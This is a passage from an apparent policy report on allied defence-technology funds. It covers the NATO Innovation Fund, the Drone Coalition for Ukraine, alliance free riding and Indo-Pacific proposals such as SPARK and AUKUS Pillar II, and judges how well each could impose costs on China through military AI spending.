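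Soviet military spending was not quite constant. Arms Control Wonk (2004) quotes the writer Frances FitzGerald, who used later CIA estimates. In her account, Soviet spending grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev then cut it back to its 1980 level. Spending on offensive nuclear weapons, where the Soviets had most reason to compete, rose by only 1.4 percent a year. American military spending was growing by an average of 8 percent.

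FitzGerald attributes the increase to Soviet leaders' earlier decisions. Some of those decisions could still have been a reaction to Carter and Reagan, because large weapons programmes take years to show up in a budget. But a brief rise of about 4 percent a year is too small to have bankrupted a state that had been spending a seventh of its output on defence for two decades.

A better argument for the build-up is that it persuaded Moscow to stop competing. In 1985 the CIA expected Soviet plans for new weapons to raise defence costs by as much as 4 percent a year for a decade, while the economy might grow by only 2 percent. At those rates, defence would have risen from 14 to 17 percent of output. The strain on some industries was worse. Weapons purchases were at most 7 percent of output but took more than a quarter of all machinery, which Gorbachev needed to rebuild civilian industry. According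 to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reports Soviet Decline in Economy*, the CIA and DIA told Congress in 1988 that this strain might explain his interest in arms control.

Several former Soviet officials have supported that view. American Heritage quotes the former KGB general Oleg Kalugin calling American policy "a catalyst for the collapse", and reports that the former foreign minister Aleksandr Bessmertnykh thought SDI had sped up the Soviet decline. But Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest foreign policy advisers, said that American pressure had "played no role" in making Moscow more conciliatory, according to the History News Network.

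Budget figures can't settle these men's disagreement about motives, but the timing of the slowdown is more helpful. Soviet weapons purchases levelled off around 1975, when American defence spending was falling after the Vietnam War, so the Soviet economy was struggling to support its military well before Reagan took office. *Cheap oil killed Soviet Union not Reagan* (2024), another blog post, attributes the Soviet collapse mainly to the price of oil and the country's need for grain.

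The American build-up probably made an existing Soviet problem look harder to solve. If outspending Moscow did work, decades of rivalry with a much richer country probably mattered more than six years of higher American budgets. In 1967, the Soviet economy was less than half the size of America's, but Moscow was spending about as much on defence and space as Washington was, excluding the Vietnam War, according to the CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967).

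This record is also in tension with the fear of an arms race. In Richardson's model, a rival that barely reacts can neither set off a spiral nor be provoked into ruinous spending.

### What would have to hold for China

China would first have to respond. Its leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely, and Pei's *China's Emerging Grand Strategy* describes them as obsessed with it. They may therefore be harder to draw into wasteful spending than Soviet leaders were.

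The response would also have to cost enough. It burdens the rival more than the original programme burdens the other side if

cost of the reply ÷ cost of the programme > rival's GDP ÷ own GDP

In 1967, the United States gave up a smaller share of its GDP than the Soviet Union did if Moscow spent more than about 50 cents to answer each American dollar. China's economy is roughly 65 percent as large as America's at market exchange rates, so Beijing would have to spend more than about 65 cents for the same to be true today. (Purchasing power parity gives the same answer if it is used for both China's spending and its GDP.) One of the better arguments for a coalition is that it lowers this threshold. The five states in the earlier example have a combined GDP of $45.6 trillion, which brings the threshold down to about 47 cents if they share the cost.

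A Chinese reply can pass this test and still do China no harm, because the country devotes so little of its economy to defence. Its official budget is about 1.3 percent of GDP, and the highest estimate used earlier is about 2 percent. At the Soviet share of 14 percent, China would be spending almost $3 trillion a year. If the allies created a $2.4 billion AI fund, the high case for 2026, and China spent ten dollars for each of theirs, the resulting $24 billion would be about 0.1 percent of Chinese GDP.

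An AI fund therefore couldn't strain China's whole economy, but it might strain the supply of a scarce good, as weapons production strained the supply of machinery in the Soviet Union. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since both the PLA and Chinese companies want them.

Finally, China must have no cheap way to respond. Drones look like a poor choice by this measure, because Chinese factories can make them in very large numbers. *US, China, and Russia Integrated Deterrence and Escalation Management*, from the US Air Force's Air University, judges that the United States is ahead in the long economic contest but behind China in the volume of weapons it can produce. Software may be no better, because the PLA already uses free Chinese models.

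Most current proposals would make American forces cheaper to lose and more expensive to attack. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* lists a 2026 thesis by Major Harry Baumeister, who wants to replace a few costly satellites with many cheap ones, so that destroying them would cost an enemy more than it gained. Another thesis on the list, by Commander Andrea Bellavia, says American aircraft carriers have led China to invest heavily in weapons to counter them. Carriers are also very expensive, so it isn't clear which side is spending more.

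*Offset X Evolved* (2025), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies competition with China, recommends dispersed forces, teams of people and machines, and an advantage in software. The strategy aims to defeat China's plans for winning a war rather than exhaust its budget. Kavanagh's *The Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (2026) finds that the rivalry is already imposing significant costs on the United States.

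The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that many of the technologies the Pentagon promised in 2014 still hadn't arrived after a decade of investment (CNAS, 2025). China has little reason to spend money countering weapons that don't exist, although admirers of the Strategic Defense Initiative believe it worried Moscow without ever being built.

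## The NATO Innovation Fund and the Drone Coalition for Ukraine

Britain before 1914 and the United States in the 1980s set their own military budgets and paid most or all of the cost. A coalition fund needs several governments to agree on who pays, who decides and what to buy. Governments have already reached such agreements for two pooled funds for military technology. The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in young companies. The Drone Coalition, a group of countries that supplies Ukraine, buys drones through a common fund. Neither fund ties its budget to what Russia or China spends.

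### Who pays for the NATO Innovation Fund and who runs it

NATO leaders agreed to create the fund at their Brussels summit in 2021 and launched it in Madrid the following year. It began with 23 member states and about €1 billion to invest over 15 years. Sweden later became the 24th member, and Canada became the 25th on 21 November 2026. *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026), from the Canadian Department of National Defence, describes Canada as the fund's first North American member.

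Canada took more than three years to join the NATO Innovation Fund. It announced its intention in 2023 and set aside C$107 million in April 2024, but a year later The Logic (2025) found it still "on the sidelines". It eventually became the 25th ally to join, and its commitment of €64.6 million took the fund's total past €1.1 billion (Dina, 2026).

Seven NATO members remain outside the fund: the United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. The fund invests directly only in companies from its member states, so start-ups in these seven countries cannot receive direct investment from it.

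NATO set up the fund but doesn't run it. The NATO Innovation Fund's *The only fund built for the Alliance* describes it as a standalone venture capital firm that makes its own investment decisions. Sifted's *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how it works. About half of the fund's investors are defence ministries, and others are state-backed investment firms such as Finland's Tesi. The governments committed their money first. A board then took office, and the governments voted on the partners, the professional investors who choose the companies. The board supervises the partners but has no seat on the committee that approves investments.

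The fund has a sister organisation called DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic. DIANA belongs to NATO and employs NATO staff. It runs competitions for start-ups, gives the winners grants and access to test sites, and takes no shares in return. A company could develop a prototype with a DIANA grant and later sell a stake to the fund.

### What the fund has bought

The fund announced its first investments in mid-2024, in five companies and four private venture capital funds. Two of the five companies worked on AI or robotics. The fund described ARX Robotics as a maker of robotic systems for mass deployment and Fractile as a developer of computing hardware that runs large neural networks faster and with less energy. The other three made rockets, lightweight materials for vehicles, and semiconductor materials in orbit.

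The fund has since invested in Tekever, whose surveillance drones fly in Ukraine, and Kraken, which builds unmanned boats. In May 2026 it led a $15 million investment in RevEng.AI, which checks AI-generated software for security flaws. AI is one of about ten technologies the fund targets, along with biotechnology, energy and hypersonic flight, so the €1.1 billion is not a military AI budget.

The NATO Innovation Fund usually starts by investing €3 million to €15 million in a company and keeps money back for later rounds. It had made more than 16 investments by mid-2025 and now reports more than 30 on its website. It also reports that other investors have put €1.52 billion into the same companies and funds.

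The €1.52 billion is weak evidence that the fund attracted investors, because some would have invested anyway. *NATO Innovation Fund* (I.Ghe., 2025), a summary of Belgian and Dutch press investigations, reports that the German rocket company Isar Aerospace, one of the fund's best-known holdings, had raised €400 million before the fund bought in. Isar has since put a rocket into orbit, which the fund describes as a first for a privately financed European company.

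The fund also takes credit for a wider change in attitudes. Before it existed, less than 5 percent of European venture capital went to defence technology, and in 2025 start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause of most of the increase, because the fund's average yearly budget is only about 1 percent of that total.

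It's too early to say whether the investments will make money, since a venture fund normally waits years to sell its stakes. Military use is easier to observe, but there is little evidence of it. Besides Tekever's flights in Ukraine, the fund lists one company's contract with Luxembourg's defence directorate and a Royal Navy test of another company's quantum sensor.

### What each member pays

Spread evenly over 15 years, the NATO Innovation Fund's €1.1 billion comes to about €73 million a year, or €2.9 million for each of its 25 members. In the worked example of a matching fund, even the smallest contributor, Australia, would pay about six times that share, and the $400 million pool would be about five times the NATO fund's yearly average. A venture fund doesn't spend evenly, though, because it buys many of its first stakes early. Unlike contributors to a fund that buys drones, its members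 may also get their money back.

The members pay unequal amounts. NATO has an established way to divide the costs of its headquarters, military commands and shared infrastructure. SIPRI's *NATO’s direct funding arrangements* explains that each ally pays an agreed percentage based on its gross national income and several other factors. NATO's *Cost share arrangements* (2024) lists these percentages, from 0.03% for Montenegro to 15.9% for Germany.

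If the innovation fund's 25 members had divided €1.1 billion in those proportions, Canada would have owed about €100 million and the Netherlands about €50 million. Canada committed €64.6 million, about a third less. The Dutch pledged more than €55 million, according to Silicon Canals' *NATO’s €1B innovation fund to be headquartered in the Netherlands*, and also got the fund's head office. These amounts look separately negotiated rather than set by a formula, though two countries are too few to show a pattern.

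### Disputes over how to run it

The fund lost four of its five founding partners between July 2024 and July 2025. Dharampal-Hornby and Lewin (2025) report in *NATO Innovation Fund chair Fiona Murray* that one of the departed partners took legal action over pay. Murray, then vice chair, told Sifted that this was normal for a new organisation that had quickly hired five people who had never worked together.

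Sifted's sources also blamed the fund's structure. The partners and the board struggled to agree on which technologies to back, when to invest, and how much to put into companies rather than other funds. One person close to the fund said, "Most countries are trying to force the NIF to invest in their country". One of the fund's investors was more positive and called the process learning by doing, but agreed that ministries and state investment funds had different interests. A matching rule wouldn't help here, because it sets only the size of the budget.

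The chair, Klaus Hommels, faced a different complaint because he also ran Lakestar, a private venture capital firm that owned shares in two of the same companies, Isar and ARX. *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025) reports that Lakestar was raising its own defence fund and mentioned his NATO role in its pitch to investors. The NATO fund called suggestions of improper influence over its investments "categorically and demonstrably false".

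Hommels stepped down in September 2025, and Murray replaced him. Hommels then became chair of a new advisory council, whose members include NATO's deputy secretary general and one of its two top commanders. Francesca Grandi of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, called the changes "cosmetic, not corrective". Her criticism seems fair on this point, because Hommels, a private defence investor, still has regular access to senior NATO officials through the fund.

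The investigations that I.Ghe. summarises also criticise the fund's costs, including €1.2 million for offices in its first year and a board of 18 people overseeing four partners and six associates. The office bill is under 2 percent of an average year's budget. The board's size is probably the greater problem, but may be hard to avoid when 24 governments want a say.

The fund's strategy changed along with its team. In July 2025 the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced two new partners with industrial experience and said it would concentrate on urgent military needs and on getting armed forces to use what its companies make. In September it added industrial production to its aims. The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) cited its own finding that Europe was 50,000 interceptor drones short of the number needed to protect 12 eastern capitals from Russian drones. The fund has only a small part of the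 money needed to close that gap, so it mostly tries to bring companies, banks and defence ministries together.

In April 2026 Ari Jónsson, a former NASA researcher, took charge of daily operations as president. A partner appointed in June leads investment through other funds, especially in countries where, according to NATO Innovation Fund (2026), capital doesn't match the pace of innovation. This may ease the pressure to invest at home, since a local fund can spread small amounts across countries with few companies ready for direct investment.

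### The Drone Coalition

The Drone Coalition began on 14 February 2024. Latvia proposed it and coordinates it with Britain. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition* lists 20 members, including Ukraine, Germany, France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not the United States. Türkiye and Belgium, which had applied by May 2025, were the last to join (Barton, 2025, *Türkiye and Belgium set to join Drone Coalition*).

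Each member of the Drone Coalition controls most of the money it contributes. Members provided €1.8 billion in drone aid in 2024 and promised €2.75 billion for 2025. The pooled part is the Common Fund, which five members started in July 2024 with pledges of €45 million, as Ukrinform's *Drone Coalition countries create EUR 45M fund for Ukraine* reported. Contributions to the fund had reached about €180 million by May 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone coalition pledges €2.75bn to support Ukraine in 2025* (2025). That is about 4 percent of what members gave or promised over the two years. There appears to be no published total for 2026.

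Britain leads the Common Fund and its purchasing. For the first tender, in June 2024, Britain and Latvia asked for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. They received 265 applications and chose 15 companies. A second tender was for strike drones that can fly at night and operate more autonomously, and for interceptors that shoot down other drones.

The second tender suggests that the coalition wants AI-guided weapons. In 2024 its members were also working to provide "AI-upgraded drones", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Drone coalition plans to set up fund for Ukraine*. But a tender only shows what the coalition wants to buy, and no public contract notice appears to confirm that the Common Fund has bought an AI-guided drone. "Autonomous operation" can also mean simply holding a course after losing the radio signal.

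The clearest delivery figures come from Latvia, which supplied nearly 5,000 combat drones in 2024 and 12,000 in the first eleven months of 2025. If the €20 million it contributed in 2024 paid for all of that year's drones, they cost about €4,000 each. At that price, €180 million would buy 45,000 drones, compared with the coalition's goal of supplying a million FPV drones. The simplest FPV drones, however, cost much less than €4,000.

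There are no reliable figures for Russian drone output. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but as a wartime leader he had reasons to exaggerate, and his figure lumps small quadcopters together with long-range attack drones. Even a third of that number would be far more than the Common Fund could buy at Latvian prices. Russian output is better compared with all the drones that Ukraine makes or receives, because the coalition only adds to that supply.

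Other donors now provide much larger sums. The European Union released €1.24 billion for Ukrainian-made drones and munitions in October 2026 (Euronews, *EU releases €1.24 billion for Ukrainian-made drones and munitions*, 2026). In November it transferred another €1.71 billion for drones, ammunition and air defence (Singsit, *Ukraine gets $1.9bn from EU to fund drones, ammunition and air defence*, 2026). The Common Fund's €180 million is about 6 percent of the two payments combined.

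### Why allies pay less than they could

Both funds depend on voluntary payments, which invites free riding. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out the theory of this problem in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated deterrence as a public good because it protects every member of an alliance, whatever each one paid. A country therefore compares the full cost of an extra dollar of defence with only its own share of the benefit. Large countries have more to protect, so they keep spending after small countries have stopped. The alliance ends up with less defence than its members would choose together, and the largest member pays a disproportionate part of it.

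Suppose a large country and a small one can pay for a shared defence project in steps of $100 million. The table shows an invented value for each step. The value falls with each step because the most useful purchases come first.

| Step | Worth to the large country | Worth to the small country | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $240 million | $80 million | $320 million |
| Second $100 million | $180 million | $60 million | $240 million |
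| Third $100 million | $120 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Fourth $100 million | $90 million | $30 million | $120 million |
| Fifth $100 million | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million |

Acting alone, the large country pays for three steps and stops, because the fourth would cost $100 million and benefit it by only $90 million. The small country pays nothing, since no step is worth $100 million to it. Yet the fourth step is worth $120 million to the two countries together, so they lose $20 million by not buying it.

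Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that allies share the cost of additional spending by agreed percentages. If the large country pays 75 percent of the fourth step and the small one pays 25 percent, the large country gets $90 million in benefits for $75 million and the small one gets $30 million for $25 million, so both gain. Neither wants the fifth step on those terms, and it isn't worth its cost to the two countries combined.

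The agreement is harder to reach if the percentages apply from the first dollar. The small country would then pay $100 million of a $400 million budget. Its net benefit would fall from $180 million to $110 million, so it would rather keep free riding. It would join only if it believed the large country would otherwise stop paying, or if membership brought other benefits.

### How well the theory fits NATO

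Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO's figures for 1964 and found that the larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. Later studies support part of the theory. In a 2018 study of NATO spending from 1968 to 2015, Justin George and Todd Sandler found that members tended to spend less when their allies spent more, as would be expected if they were free riding. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer concluded in 2015 that most of the smaller allies were free riding, but that a country's size didn't explain the extent of its free riding.

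Recent budgets fit the part about size even less well. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia each spent a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States did. These countries are close to Russia and can't be sure that help would arrive in time, so defence is only partly a public good, because their own forces protect them in a way that an ally's forces on another continent don't.

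Economists have extended the theory to cover this by adding benefits that a country gets only if it pays. Both funds rely on such benefits. Latvia has a small economy but leads the Drone Coalition, and its defence ministry says that taking part has significantly advanced Latvian drone manufacturing. When Canada joined the innovation fund, its ministers talked mainly about capital, customers and jobs for Canadian companies.

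Private benefits attract members, but they also change what the fund buys. A country that joined to help its own companies will press the fund to invest in them, which is what Sifted's source complained about. A coalition that bought only the best equipment, wherever it came from, would probably face more free riding.

### Whether a matching rule would reduce free riding

A matching rule with fixed shares would prevent one kind of free riding, in which a member waits to see what the others pledge and then offers less. The Drone Coalition gives its members more freedom over how much they contribute. Latvia's foreign minister announced €15 million for 2026, down from the €20 million planned for drone purchases in 2025, according to European Pravda's *Latvia set to allocate €15m for Drone Capability Coalition in 2026* (2025).

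But fixed shares apply only to countries that join, and Canada's long delay shows how slow joining can be even for a government that has promised the money. A member could also pay its full share and cut its own spending on military AI by the same amount. The pool would then be the right size, but the alliance's total spending would not have risen. To prevent that, the rule would also have to set a minimum for national budgets, but the allies don't publish comparable figures for AI.

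Members' shares also change over time. Under pressure from Donald Trump for fairer burden-sharing, NATO agreed in 2019 to cut the American share of its common budgets from about 22 percent to about 16 percent, the same as Germany's. Canada and most of the European members had to pay more.

A matching rule would add disputes about the total budget. In the two-country example, the best budget is $400 million, which a 25 percent matching rate produces if the rival's spending is estimated at $1.6 billion. If analysts raised the estimate to $2.0 billion, the budget would rise to $500 million, and both countries would be paying for a fifth step that isn't worth its cost to either. Both would then at least have the same reason to challenge the new estimate.

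The dispute would be worse if each country's share of the bill didn't reflect what it gains. If the bill were split equally, each step would cost each country $50 million. The small country would want to stop after two steps and prefer an estimate of $0.8 billion, while the large country would want all five steps and an estimate of at least $2.0 billion. Published estimates of Chinese military AI purchases cover a wider range than that, so both could find analysts to support them.

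A matching rule would therefore probably reduce free riding within the pool but increase disputes over the estimate. Members could limit those disputes by agreeing in advance on who makes the estimate and how often it can change. The two existing funds avoid these disputes because their budgets are the sum of what governments were willing to pay, but as a result nobody can say whether those budgets are large enough.

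### Arguments about rivals and investors

The main published objection to the innovation fund's purpose comes from *NATO takes the plunge into the world of venture capital*, a 2024 article in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint. The article argues that NATO created the fund in the name of great-power competition and that such language will probably worsen relations with China and Russia. It notes that Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, named both countries when he explained the need for a technological lead, and that a former NATO official proposed similar funds for allied countries in Asia.

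The article gives no evidence that Beijing or Moscow has changed its policy because of the fund. A budget of €73 million a year, spread over ten technologies, is unlikely to matter much to either government compared with NATO's other spending or the war in Ukraine. The objection would be stronger against a matching fund, whose rules would name the rival and whose budget would respond to every rise in that rival's spending.

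The other objection concerns domestic politics. Venture investors need large returns, and a defence start-up has few customers besides governments, so its backers have a strong reason to seek political influence. In the United States, according to the article, investors such as Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt backed defence companies, and people in these circles financed election campaigns, placed associates in presidential administrations and lobbied for contracts. The article predicts that European investors will do the same. The dispute about Hommels, which became public the following year, gives this warning some support, although nobody has shown that he influenced the fund's investments.

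The article also criticized the fund for having no clear limits on what it would support. The fund has since published some. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026) rules out companies whose main business is cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even though NATO relies on nuclear deterrence. It does not rule out lethal autonomous weapons, and says only that international humanitarian law applies to them and that an existing UN convention on conventional weapons is the right place to discuss them.

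Hommels and Murray (2024), then the NATO Innovation Fund's chair and vice chair, made the case for it in *Venture capital could be NATO’s ultimate weapon. Here’s why*. They argue that promising companies need money from somewhere, and that allied investment keeps adversaries from buying influence over them. They add that adopting the same technology across the alliance costs each government less than developing its own.

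The argument about adversaries' money is plausible for a small company with few other offers, but weaker for one like Isar that had already raised hundreds of millions of euros. The savings depend on several governments buying the same product, and the fund can't make them do that. It reports more than 100 "adoption campaigns" to persuade them, but that figure doesn't show how many led to a purchase. The Drone Coalition can get equipment into use more directly because its members order the drones themselves and Ukraine needs them immediately.

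## Proposals for a joint defence technology fund in the Indo-Pacific

America's allies around the Pacific have no pooled fund like NATO's or the Drone Coalition's. Most proposals for one start from AUKUS, a defence technology pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Pillar I of the pact is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, which will enter service in the early 2030s at the earliest. Pillar II covers six fields of newer technology, including AI and autonomy, and has two working groups, one on innovation and one on information sharing. Each government pays for Pillar II out of its own budget rather than through a pooled fund.

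### What Pillar II has produced and what Washington pays for it

Pillar II was supposed to produce results faster than the submarines. According to *Impact and effort* (2026), by the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, a growing number of experts call it a "solution in search of a problem", with too many goals to deliver quick successes. The centre credits the three governments with aligning their export controls and running joint trials of AI and unmanned vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence and its partners announced the first large joint project only on 30 May 2026. It is due to deliver sensors and other payloads for unmanned submarines from 2027.

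The American budget for Pillar II is small. *Making AUKUS work* (Silverberg, Sharpe and Murray, 2025) lists three sums for fiscal 2024. An appropriations act provided $12.5 million for "AUKUS innovation initiatives" and $14.7 million for prize competitions. That year's defence authorization act authorized $25 million for the innovation initiatives. Authorization acts set limits but don't provide money, so adding the $25 million would probably count some of the spending twice. The paper describes the 2025 request of $79.8 million as three times the 2024 budget, which is correct if that budget was the $27.2 million in appropriations, but not if it was the $52.2 million total of all three sums.

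The nearest figure for 2026 is the $173.0 million the Pentagon requested for a research programme on defence innovation with other countries, listed in HigherGov's *International Innovation Initiatives*. The programme's description doesn't name AUKUS, so the pact's share could be much smaller, though other budget lines may also pay for Pillar II. The total Congress approved does not appear to be public. Even the full request is well below the $286 million the United States would pay into the $400 million pool in the worked example.

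Silverberg and colleagues argue that the need far exceeds these sums, noting that Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent $30 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, the four companies would spend $79.8 million in about six hours. But most of their research is for commercial products, so the comparison doesn't show how much Pillar II needs.

### The SPARK proposal

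Their answer is a regional body called SPARK, the Strategic Partnership for Accelerated Research and Knowledge in Defense, which they proposed in March 2025 through the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Elliot Silverberg and Jacob Sharpe worked for a board that advises the Pentagon, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Rob Murray created NATO's innovation programmes and ran them for a time. (He is not Fiona Murray, who now chairs the NATO fund.)

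SPARK would put grants, testing, investment and production under one central office, while NATO divides this work between DIANA and its innovation fund. The office might be in a neutral country in the region and would have rotating leadership. SPARK would begin with the three AUKUS members and be open to other countries. Its test sites and start-up programmes in particular are meant to reach Japan, South Korea, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the Philippines and India.

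A start-up would enter SPARK by winning a prize competition, and would receive a first grant, a mentor and free use of test facilities. SPARK would also assign it a military expert, because companies in DIANA's programme still hear too rarely from the people who would use their products. After a second review, the company could get money to cover the gap between a working prototype and the first large order, known as the "valley of death".

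SPARK would finance companies mainly through long-term loans and loan guarantees on very favourable terms, whereas the NATO fund buys shares. According to the proposal, few lenders serve young defence companies working on advanced technology, while venture capital is already available. A guarantee also costs a government little unless the borrower defaults.

Loans are a poor fit for the riskiest companies, though. In a hypothetical example, a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups. Six fail, three keep their value and one becomes worth ten times as much. If the fund bought shares, it gets back $130 million. If it made loans that earn 30 percent interest in total, each of the four surviving companies repays $13 million, however successful it is, and the fund gets back only $52 million of the $100 million it lent.

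Lending suits a company that has orders and needs a factory better than one still doing research. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital already makes loans of up to $150 million per project, according to *Follow the Money* (Skipper, 2026). SPARK would also lend for research, so its members would have to accept losses or choose borrowers very cautiously.

SPARK would match commercial investment with government money to help companies expand production. It would not tie its budget to China's spending. The proposal does not specify a matching ratio. If the ratio were one to one, a company that raised $20 million from private investors would get another $20 million from the fund.

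If a fund only matched private investment, everyone could see the sum to match, as with matched donations to charity, but the public budget would depend on how much investors spent. The United States Studies Centre cites a 31 percent fall in American venture capital deals between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were high. The fund would tend to shrink in such a year, even if China was buying more.

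SPARK's purchasing arm is meant to get armed forces to buy what its companies make, which the NATO fund has struggled to do. It is modelled on the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology through faster contracts. The proposal describes new kinds of contract and help for companies that are scaling up production, but doesn't say whether SPARK would order equipment with its members' money. Without that power, companies would still depend on each defence ministry for orders.

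Until the end of 2027, SPARK would concentrate on technology that is nearly ready, such as unmanned systems, cyber defence and secure communications. After that, it would expand research and prototypes. AI is listed among the longer-term projects, although many of the unmanned systems in the first phase would also use it.

No government appears to have set up SPARK, although more than half of its planned first phase has passed. The plan also relied on strengthening Replicator, an American drone programme that the Pentagon has since folded into another office. The proposal includes no formula for dividing the cost and no total budget, so it is unclear whether SPARK would be closer in size to Pillar II or to the Pentagon's drone request.

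### A fund for the three AUKUS members

The United States Studies Centre had already proposed something narrower, a venture capital fund that only Australia, Britain and the United States would set up. The proposal starts from the AUKUS Defence Investors Network, created in December 2023. The network has more than 300 investment firms and family offices as members but no money of its own, and some in the industry complain that it hasn't made clear what the governments want investors to finance, or by when.

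The centre wants private investors to put money into the fund itself, alongside the governments, mainly because AUKUS has only three members, while the NATO fund had 24. Three countries paying the NATO fund's average contribution would raise only about €130 million over 15 years. The United States could pay more than the average, but it hasn't joined the NATO fund.

| | SPARK | United States Studies Centre's fund |
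|---|---|---|
| Members | The AUKUS countries, then others in the region | The AUKUS countries |
| Main form of finance | Loans and guarantees | Venture capital |
| Private money | Matched with public money, company by company | Invested in the fund |
| Purchasing | Its own purchasing arm | None |
| Management | A central office with rotating leaders | Professional investors |
| Total budget | Not stated | Not stated |

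The centre also wants governments to stay out of investment decisions. It relies on a 2010 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, which found that government-backed venture capital did best when officials provided money but didn't control the business. The NATO fund's experience also supports this view, because countries have pressed it to invest within their own borders.

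The centre says that military technology takes seven to ten years to develop, while venture investors usually want returns in three to five. If the fund took private money, its investors might therefore steer it towards software that sells quickly to civilian customers. They could also have a conflict of interest if they owned shares in companies the fund was considering, as critics said the NATO fund's first chair did. The fund would also have to check where their money came from, since a rival could invest through an intermediary. It would be simpler to keep the fund public and let private investors invest in the same companies, as they already do with the NATO fund.

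The larger obstacle is probably a lack of American interest. Washington said the NATO fund overlapped with its own programmes, and the centre suspects that a preference for American industry also mattered. The Trump administration's review of AUKUS ended with an order to go "full steam ahead" on the submarines, but comparatively little is publicly known about its conclusions on Pillar II, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* (2026).

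Earlier cooperation in the region is not encouraging either. In 2018 the United States, Japan and Australia formed a partnership to finance infrastructure. Skipper, a former adviser to Australia's foreign minister, writes that it struggled to pool capital or agree on a list of projects and ended up mostly coordinating. She still wants the same three countries to lead an Indo-Pacific fund for "critical industries", financed by public money and some of the region's pension savings. That fund would pay for projects in areas such as energy, factories and data centres, so it would resemble Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, more than a military AI fund.

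Australia has announced a defence venture fund of up to $350 million for AI, quantum technology and other fields, and Britain has invested in security technology through a state fund since 2018. These national funds make a joint fund easier to run, because each country gains experienced staff, but they also give finance ministers a reason to call a joint fund a duplicate.

### The Japanese-British scheme

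The prime ministers of Japan and Britain, Takaichi Sanae and Keir Starmer, met in London on 14 June 2026. *Japan-UK Summit Meeting and Working Lunch (Summary)*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, mentions the establishment of a "Japan-UK coordinated funding scheme" for innovation, but does not give its size or say that it covers defence. News reports that month described a joint fund for start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses, which is much more than the two governments committed to in the official documents.

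The texts that mention defence don't announce a fund. In the UK government's legally non-binding *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, the two countries promise to "explore new approaches to mobilise investment" in defence and dual-use technology. The *Japan-UK Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, encourages investment in both directions and joint work to bring dual-use products to market.

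The scheme is probably an agreement that the two countries' funding agencies signed the same day. NEDO (2026), the Japanese agency for industrial research, says the agreement with its British counterpart, Innovate UK, will lead to joint programmes. A Japanese trade agency will help match the resulting technologies with companies that need them. This is a third meaning of "matching", also unrelated to a rival's budget. The announcement doesn't mention a sum or a shared account.

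NEDO's existing arrangement with 15 countries, including Britain, shows how such a scheme can work. *ディープテック･スタートアップ支援基金 国際共同研究開発*, a NEDO notice about international research by Japanese start-ups, sets out the terms for 2025. A Japanese start-up and a foreign company each apply to their own country's agency, which pays part of their costs. NEDO covers up to two-thirds of the start-up's costs for two to three years, to a maximum of ¥100 million (less than $1 million) per project. AI and robotics are eligible.

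If the new scheme follows this model, each government's money will stay in its own country rather than go into a pooled fund. Neither government can free ride, because a project needs both to pay. But both agencies have to approve the same project, and neither can shift its money to a better company in the other country.

### Export rules and access to computing power

The main objection to all these proposals is that export controls, not a lack of money, hold the allies back. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict transfers of American military technology, and separate US regulations cover dual-use technology. Even with a larger fund, an allied company that builds a part covered by these rules into its drone may still need US government permission to sell the drone to a third country.

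Silverberg and colleagues largely agree, and write that these rules still obstruct joint innovation despite reforms under three presidents. AUKUS members won an exemption from ITAR after years of lobbying, but its value depends on whether companies use it, and some fear that the harsh penalties for small mistakes outweigh the benefits. Because the exemption was written for AUKUS, it also complicates SPARK's planned expansion to countries such as Japan and South Korea.

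A newer version of the objection concerns computing power. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which links the US Department of Energy's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) criticises the order for setting out detailed ways for American companies to use the machines while offering foreign partners only possible collaboration "to the extent appropriate". That December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American.

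Sofi, an AI governance researcher, argues that the most demanding military AI, such as systems that learn from sonar recordings and recommend when to fire, needs supercomputers of this size. He considers the alternatives inadequate. Britain is planning a comparable supercomputer for 2027, with money that could otherwise buy sensors or vehicles. Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon, also due in 2027, but would have to negotiate security terms for each programme.

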